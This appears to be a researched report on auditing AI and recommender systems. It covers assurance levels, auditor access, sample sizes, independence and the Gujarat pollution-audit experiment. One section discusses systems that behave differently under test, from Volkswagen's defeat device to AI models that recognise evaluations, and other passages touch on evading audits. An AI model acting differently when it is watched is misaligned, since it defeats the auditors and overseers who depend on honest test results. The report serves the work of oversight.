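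This solution works only where someone can define the outcome. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI in general. Auditors in such a field need some freedom to follow up what they find, as well as criteria from a source the public trusts. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards lack that credibility.

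*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 but set January dates for their control standards. If the auditors are meant to apply those standards, the companies will have hired them before finishing the criteria for the audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can apply the same criterion to the same platform and justify very different degrees of confidence in their conclusions. ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as that Vidlark kept to its cap. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. In a clean report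 of this kind, the auditor would state that they found no reason to believe Vidlark had exceeded its cap, which is a weaker claim, especially if they examined little evidence.

An auditor giving limited assurance might interview Vidlark's staff and check that quarterly totals look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the same auditor would probably need more detailed data, tests of whether Vidlark's internal controls work, and evidence from outside the company. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above trivial to just below reasonable, so the IAASB requires the report to summarise what the auditor did.

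The criteria and the materiality threshold are the same for reasonable and limited assurance. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, because a firm could then get a more favorable report by withholding its files. If a qualified conclusion isn't enough, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Auditors test samples, rely on judgement, and work mostly with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

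### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for frontier AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level and duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still assumes | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Achievable, with early pilots done |
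| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some internals of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, incident information and staff across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
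| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities, with unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Nobody has a completely new evasion technique or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could catch a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but not one that takes unusual skill to elicit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run. AAL-3 should reveal most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as two rival governments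 checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

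The scale's main advantage over a bare "pass" is that it makes the auditor's assumptions explicit. But it combines several things in one number, so some audits fit none of its levels well. For example, an auditor could spend a year inspecting every detail of one model and learn nothing about the company's other models. AAL-1 is also modest for an audit, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it would not qualify as one under some standards in other fields.

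### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often the auditor catches a failing and on how common failings are. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms have a serious failing. An auditor who catches 70% of failings fails 140 of these firms and passes 60. The auditor also wrongly fails 5% of the 800 sound firms and passes the other 760. Of the 820 firms that pass, 60 have a serious failing, or about 7%. Before the audit the chance was 20%, so a pass is some evidence that a firm is sound.

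Now suppose the auditor catches only 20% of failings. Then 160 bad firms pass along with the 760 sound ones, and the chance that a passed firm has a serious failing is 160 in 920, or about 17%, compared with 20% before the audit.

In general, if *b* is the share of firms with a serious failing, *c* the share of failings the auditor catches and *w* the share of sound firms the auditor wrongly fails, then

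chance of a failing after a pass = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)].

If half of all firms have a serious failing, a firm that passes the better auditor's audit still has a 24% chance of having one. The same certificate therefore gives less assurance in an industry where serious failings are more common.

A fail from the weak auditor is much more informative than a pass. This auditor fails 40 bad firms and 40 sound ones, so a fail raises the chance that a firm has a serious failing from 20% to 50%.

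A second audit can help a great deal. If another auditor, as good as the better one, examines all the firms and makes mistakes independently of the first, only about 2% of the firms that pass both audits have a serious failing. But two auditors who use the same test on the same documents will tend to miss the same things, so the second audit adds little.

These percentages are illustrative, not estimates for real audits. The IAASB notes that auditors usually can't put a number on the level of assurance, and the AALs describe the kinds of failing an auditor can catch rather than the proportion. The catch rate also differs between careless and dishonest firms. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may find most honest mistakes but very little fraud, in which case most of the 60 bad firms that pass would be ones that hid something.

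### How long a conclusion lasts

These figures describe a firm on the day of the audit. If Vidlark updates its recommender every week, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious failing that nobody then fixes, the chance that it has a serious failing grows from 7% to about 20% within fifteen weeks. By then, readers have no more reason for confidence than they had before the audit. After a year, the chance is about 45%.

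Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and the settings of its safety filters, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They match the timing of reviews to how fast the thing under review changes. For Vidlark, an auditor might check once or twice a year who can approve changes to the ranking, since this changes slowly. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Between reviews, software would count the dieting videos every day and alert the auditor if their share approached 5%.

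An event-triggered review catches a risky change soon after it happens, but only if the auditor hears about it and everyone agrees on what counts as a change. Brundage and colleagues find no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new audit. Too low a threshold would have the auditor reviewing every weekly update, while too high a threshold would let Vidlark change its recommender completely in small steps. Automated monitoring can catch gradual drift without anyone having to report it.

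Neither method helps if the tests go out of date, and Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Monitoring software also counts only what its designers programmed it to count. Vidlark's definition of a dieting video leaves out the clips that mock fat people, so those clips could fill every teenager's feed without setting off an alert.

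## What an auditor is allowed to see

Even with a precise criterion, an auditor can judge Vidlark only on the evidence they can get. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the system itself, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs to produce an answer. Grey-box access gives part of what white-box access gives. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of the firm's own tests.

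The known voluntary audits of leading AI models had relied mainly on black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. They conclude that this access is too limited for a rigorous audit, and that readers can't interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had.

Language models and image classifiers accept whatever the auditor types or uploads. An outsider often can't test a recommender this way, because its input is somebody's viewing history. Auditors of recommenders therefore use a wider range of evidence.

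| Kind of access | What it can establish about a recommender | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | What people post and what a search returns | Who saw it |
| Test accounts | What the app shows to a profile the auditor invented | How many real users have feeds like that |
| Data donated by users | What the volunteers saw | What everyone else saw |
| Black-box queries | How the ranking responds when the auditor changes one input | That no other input causes a failure |
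| Logs and experiment results | What all users saw, and what a change in the ranking caused | Effects that the platform never recorded |
| White-box access | What the ranking rewards and which signals it can use | What users saw |
| Documents and staff interviews | What managers knew and why they chose a design | Whether the system works as they describe |

### Public pages, test accounts and volunteers

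The simplest method is scraping, in which a program clicks through a site and records what it finds. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), a British survey of audit methods, warns that a small change to a site's layout can break such a program. Some platforms also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually get only the content that survived moderation. If Vidlark deletes a dieting video after a day, a researcher who collects data once a week may never learn that thousands of teenagers watched it.

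Platforms have also withdrawn some of these channels. Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*).

Test accounts, also called sock puppets, let an auditor see what the recommender shows a particular kind of user. An auditor can create pairs of accounts that differ only in their stated age and have them watch the same videos. If the feeds consistently differ, age is probably the reason. But the Ada Lovelace Institute describes sock puppets as at best a proxy for real people's experience.

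Volunteers can give auditors real user data by installing a browser extension that records what they see. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, values donated data because the platform does not control it, whereas most third-party audits required by law depend on information from the audited platform. But volunteers may differ from other users. A girl hiding an eating disorder from her parents, for example, is unlikely to share her feed with a researcher. In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that researchers had demonstrated this method only on desktop computers, while teenagers mostly use their phones.

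### How many recommendations are enough

Suppose that 2% of the videos Vidlark recommends to fourteen-year-olds are about dieting, and an outside auditor wants to know whether an update raises the share to 3%. The auditor runs one group of test accounts before the update and a new group after it. By the usual convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If all recommendations were independent of one another, the number needed in each group would be

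*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For 2% and 3%, *n* is about 3,800.

Recommendations to the same account are not independent, because an account that gets one dieting video is more likely to get another. If each account collects 50 recommendations and the correlation within an account is 0.1, the auditor must multiply the sample size *n* by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.9. Each group then needs about 22,500 recommendations, from about 450 accounts.

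Running the accounts for longer hardly helps, because with this correlation the auditor needs at least 380 accounts per group, however many videos each one watches. The *Wall Street Journal* used a hundred accounts on TikTok. An auditor who split that many into two groups of 50, with 50 recommendations per account, would reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new share were nearly 6%. An experiment of that size can reveal a large effect, but finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

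The auditor also can't tell from a large sample what caused a change. If Vidlark releases its update in early January, dieting videos may become more common because of New Year's resolutions rather than the update. Sekwenz and colleagues note that EU rules require auditors of very large platforms to justify the size of their samples and how they drew them.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Outsiders have sometimes found a great deal with black-box access alone. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Anyone could buy access, so the researchers didn't need the companies' consent. They submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were right 88% to 94% of the time, but they misclassified between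 a fifth and a third of the darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate in the 2018 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
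| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had improved substantially, and two of them now did far better than the newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public exposure pushed companies to fix the problem. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first test, and the three named companies knew which kinds of faces a retest would contain.

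*Gender Shades* had advantages that an audit of Vidlark would lack. The researchers could submit any photograph they liked, they had a label to compare each answer with, and the software gave the same answer to every customer. A recommender's output depends on the viewer, and there is no correct feed to compare it with.

### The limits of black-box queries

Black-box testing can find failures but can't guarantee that there are none. If an auditor sends 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly 300 times daily. This bound holds only for requests like the ones in the sample, so it doesn't cover someone who deliberately chooses requests to misuse the system.

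Casper and colleagues add that black-box access hides how the parts of a system work together. Suppose Vidlark's ranking model strongly favours dieting videos, but a separate filter removes most of them before they reach teenagers. The auditor sees an acceptable feed and doesn't know that it depends on the filter.

*Gender Shades* measured errors from outside the systems it tested but could not trace them to a cause. Auditors of language models can't solve this problem by asking a model for its reasons, because the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached its answer.

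A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works regardless of how developers built the system, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view. An auditor who has read all of Vidlark's documents but never seen a feed would also be poorly informed. Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include Casper, want auditors of frontier AI companies to see training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, with more access for audits meant to give greater assurance.

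### Logs, code and people

With exposure logs, an auditor of Vidlark could count the dieting videos among all recommendations to accounts registered to teenagers, instead of estimating their share with test accounts. Experiment results would let the auditor separate the effect of a new ranking from the effect of New Year's resolutions in January, because the resolutions affect users with the old and new rankings equally. Even if the company recorded only watch time in the experiment, an auditor with the logs could count the dieting videos recommended to each group.

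The auditor still has to know what else the company changed during the experiment. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* cites Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election as a case where undisclosed changes to the algorithm can bias the results.

White-box access helps most with rare failures. An auditor who can see a model's gradients knows how a small change in each input would change the output, and can use them to search for a failure instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that such methods find inputs that look like gibberish to people, which a human tester would probably never try. An auditor can also fine-tune a model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has kept harmful abilities its developer tried to remove.

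The contents of a model can even provide evidence that it isn't doing something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting its answers in this way. An auditor could use the same method to look for signs that Vidlark's ranking model picks out teenagers who feel bad about their bodies. If a classifier found such signs, the auditor would still have to show that the model uses them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still being researched.

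An auditor who reads the code can learn what the ranking rewards, such as how much weight it gives to finishing a video. But the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the code doesn't readily show the effects on users, and that engineers at large companies rarely understand how the whole platform works. Two platforms with identical code would produce different feeds if their users differed.

Documents and interviews can explain why the company made its choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that inspectors look at a company's policies, the processes staff use to apply them, and the outcomes. Internal test results save time because they let the auditor focus on what the company hasn't tested. But employees may be mistaken or guarded in interviews, so the auditor needs to check important statements against the logs.

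### Systems that behave differently under test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. It used signals such as speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on roads. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software.

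Any system can behave differently under test, even if nobody intends it, by responding to some difference between the test and normal use. If 450 new accounts all connect from one university and watch every clip for ten seconds, Vidlark's spam defences might flag them and show them a blander feed. A language model can learn from its training data what tests look like. Recent AI models have generated text saying they might be in a test, as the UK AI Security Institute found with one model in December 2026. Such a model doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but an auditor can no longer assume that good behaviour in the test will carry over to normal use.

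The West Virginia researchers' approach also works for software. An auditor can compare the software's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use, for example by checking Vidlark's test accounts against recordings from volunteers. If the volunteers see far more dieting videos than similar test accounts do, something is wrong with the test or with the platform. An auditor with access to the code could also find a rule that treats suspected auditors differently, although a learned response would be much harder to find.

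### Checking that the audited system is the deployed one

A firm might also give the auditor a different system from the one its customers use, deliberately or by mistake. For a fixed model, the auditor can check for this by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one digit changes. If the model on the firm's live servers has the same fingerprint, it is the same model. The auditor has to compute the second fingerprint too, or have some other reason to trust it. The check doesn't cover the filters and settings around the model, and the fingerprint would change daily at a platform that retrains its recommender every day.

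Another method is to send both versions the same inputs and compare the answers statistically. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models, whose parameters are public. Eleven gave measurably different answers from the originals. Those providers were not necessarily dishonest, since providers often compress models to save money, but an audit of the original would not fully apply to those eleven.

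Auditors should check logs as well. Hacohen suggests using data from users to corroborate what platforms report, and a few volunteers can be enough to reveal gaps. Suppose Vidlark's logs omit 1% of the videos that teenagers saw. If volunteers record 500 recommendations and the auditor looks for each one in the logs, there is a 99% chance that at least one is missing, assuming the gaps are random. If Vidlark knew who the volunteers were, it could make sure that its logs for them were complete.

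### Secrecy and secure review

Firms that refuse access say it could compromise users' privacy, help attackers, or let competitors copy their ranking systems. These risks are real, but they arise mostly when information leaves the company, and auditors can often do their work without removing it.

Vidlark's auditor could count dieting videos by writing a query, running it on the company's servers and leaving with only the totals. Casper and colleagues describe similar arrangements for AI models. An auditor can run tests through an API that never releases the parameters, or develop the tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. Designing such an API is an open research problem, partly because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

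Auditors who need deeper access can work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff.

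In a secure review, the auditors depend on the company's computers and staff, and the company may be able to see which tests they run. A non-disclosure agreement that protects trade secrets can also suppress embarrassing results unless it specifies what the auditors may publish. Companies sometimes have good reason to refuse a particular request, so Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the company can object and someone else decides. That seems better than letting the company withhold whole categories of evidence.

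Some of the objections to access look self-serving. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that platforms have called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to paying customers. In 2021 Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point about the limits of reading code, but that is a reason to give auditors other evidence in addition to the code.

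### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who work without a firm's permission risk being sued or banned. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Raji describes companies that filed civil suits or sought criminal charges under anti-hacking laws to stop outside auditors from gathering data. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to collect political advertisements. Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy.

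In 2020 a federal court in Washington considered the case of academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. It concluded that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the main American anti-hacking law. Sites could still delete the profiles or sue for breach of contract.

A safe harbour would go further by protecting good-faith researchers from legal action. The main argument against a broad one is that bad actors can pose as researchers. For example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz run by a Cambridge University academic, and most of those users had never taken the quiz. Brundage and colleagues therefore want targeted safe harbours only for auditors who follow established good practice. Such a rule would easily cover a researcher who runs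 test accounts on Vidlark and publishes totals, but it would exclude one who copies teenagers' private messages.

Legal protection lets outsiders use what they can already access, but it doesn't entitle them to logs or experiment results. Raji proposed that American regulators use their own powers to obtain data for certified auditors. The European Union has partly done this for researchers.

### Data access under Article 40

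Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. For non-public data, a national regulator must first vet them. Applicants must show, among other things, that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

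The regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the decision. If it approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can then ask for changes, and mediation may follow, according to Matheson, an Irish law firm. Researchers get the data through an API or a secure processing environment, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from HAKOM, the Croatian regulator. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold. Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that a catalogue doesn't list. This matters because the catalogues have so far been highly superficial, according to Bruns's notes.

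The route for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025, and *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application made on the first day. The team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven criteria. The team had failed even to prove that its members worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

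Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators published guidance, and treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure. They also defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. But two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot for this process, so less experienced researchers will probably struggle too. Funding is also an obstacle because researchers need it to pursue access and may need access to win it.

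Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. Bruns's notes still recorded no approvals in mid-September.

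The route for public data has produced more enforcement. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were not giving researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission fined X in its first decision under the Act, and in July 2026 it accepted X's compliance plan, which covers researchers' access (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the maximum fine for a breach at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

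In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues argue that the EU should also give journalists and civil society groups access to platform data. They criticise the AI Act for giving researchers no comparable right to data about AI products. That gap narrowed for one product in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Vetted researchers can now apply for its data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

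## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can have full access to the evidence and still lack independence. Independence depends on who selects the auditor, who sets the fee and who can withhold it. It also depends on whether the auditor sells the client other services or has worked with the same managers for years. The client may control publication and keep bad results private. The auditor may also rely on the client's own tools, for example by using Vidlark's software to identify dieting videos.

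An audit can do well on some of these points and badly on others. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits of AI agents on three scales: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's and the auditee's systems share components that would fail together, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays Vidlark's auditor, but the auditor labels videos with the same AI model as Vidlark's filter. The audit would still get a low grade, because the auditor would tend to miss the same clips as the filter.

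Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. If the mistakes of any two checkers have correlation ρ, then *n* checkers are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five checkers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two. Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges.

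### When honesty pays

Suppose the auditor finds that Vidlark has exceeded its 5% cap on dieting videos, and Vidlark wants a clean report. Let *L* be the profit the auditor expects to lose by telling the truth, *q* the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *F* the penalty if that happens. For an auditor who cares only about money, honesty pays only if

*q* × *F* > *L*.

Suppose the auditor makes 0.3 million a year from Vidlark and sees a 60% chance that an honest report would lose it the client, which it would otherwise keep for five more years. Then *L* is 0.3 × 5 × 0.6, or 0.9 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed 0.9 / 0.05, or 18 million.

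A small consultancy would go bankrupt before it paid 18 million, so a fine that large deters it no more than a fine equal to everything it owns. An auditor can also lose other clients after a scandal, which gives a large auditor more reason to be honest. But size and reputation did not prevent Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron, and an auditor known for leniency may attract clients who want a lenient audit.

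An auditor that does other business with the client has more to lose by reporting honestly. If the auditor also earns 0.6 million a year by advising Vidlark, *L* triples to 2.7 million and the penalty must exceed 54 million. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Toffel (2017) lists both keeping the client and selling it something else as reasons for private inspectors to downplay the problems they observe.

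A reform can change any of the three terms. If someone other than Vidlark assigns the auditor, *L* falls towards zero. If random checks raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%, the necessary penalty falls from 18 million to 4.5 million.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on such reforms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year field experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most plants hired and paid a private firm to do it. On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

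Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

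- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
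- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
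|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particulates that fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of particulates in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The back-checks found that 59% did. Plants may have caused part of this gap, since they knew the audit date and could run their pollution controls that day. But plants under the new rules could do the same, and running the controls that day would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

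The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they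 give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants just above it.

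Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules (random assignment, central payment at a fixed fee, back-checks and accuracy pay) as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much any single rule contributed. Accuracy pay and back-checks may each have helped. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors under the old rules also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, but the researchers call this evidence tentative.

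They also give reasons why the parts may need one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can simply keep the extra money. Back-checks alone leave the client free to reward leniency. An auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions and that the results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

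The experiment applies best to audits that a second team can repeat. Another auditor could count Vidlark's dieting videos again from the same logs, and a regulator could pay the first auditor for accuracy. It would be much harder to check a judgement that Vidlark's safety staff have enough influence over its engineers, because two honest auditors might disagree.

Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and that it introduced them in January 2015. That list does not include pay for accuracy, so the state did not adopt exactly what the experiment had tested. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments, and plants pay a fixed cost. An audited firm can evidently pay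 for its own audit without gaining influence over it, provided it can't choose the auditor or change the fee.

India's national Environment Audit Rules of 29 August 2025 assign auditors at random and exclude anyone with personal, financial or professional links to a project, including past consultancy, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

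### Emissions tests and factory audits

Drivers can shop for a lenient car inspector, much as Gujarat's plants did for auditors. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners are less likely to return to a testing station that fails their vehicle. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sharp drop in emissions results right at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The cars are very unlikely to have become that much cleaner overnight, so inspectors were probably adjusting the results.

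Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, analysed millions of vehicle tests in a state that had outsourced inspections to private companies. Stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. The way a company governed its stations also mattered, and Pierce and Toffel suggest that standardised procedures and internal monitoring can make inspections stricter. A consultancy that audits Vidlark could likewise have a separate team review the work before publication, although that team would share the consultancy's interest in keeping the client.

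Financial auditors seem to respond to the prospect of other work too. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found lower audit quality when clients were willing to buy further services. Another found no such effect on independent expert reports for takeover targets, so cross-selling may not be equally harmful everywhere. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that, as large accountancy and consulting firms move into platform audits, subcontracting, diverse portfolios and tight timelines could dilute the methods researchers have developed for auditing algorithms.

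Clothing brands, toy companies and other buyers also hire auditors to inspect their suppliers' factories. In 2012, auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

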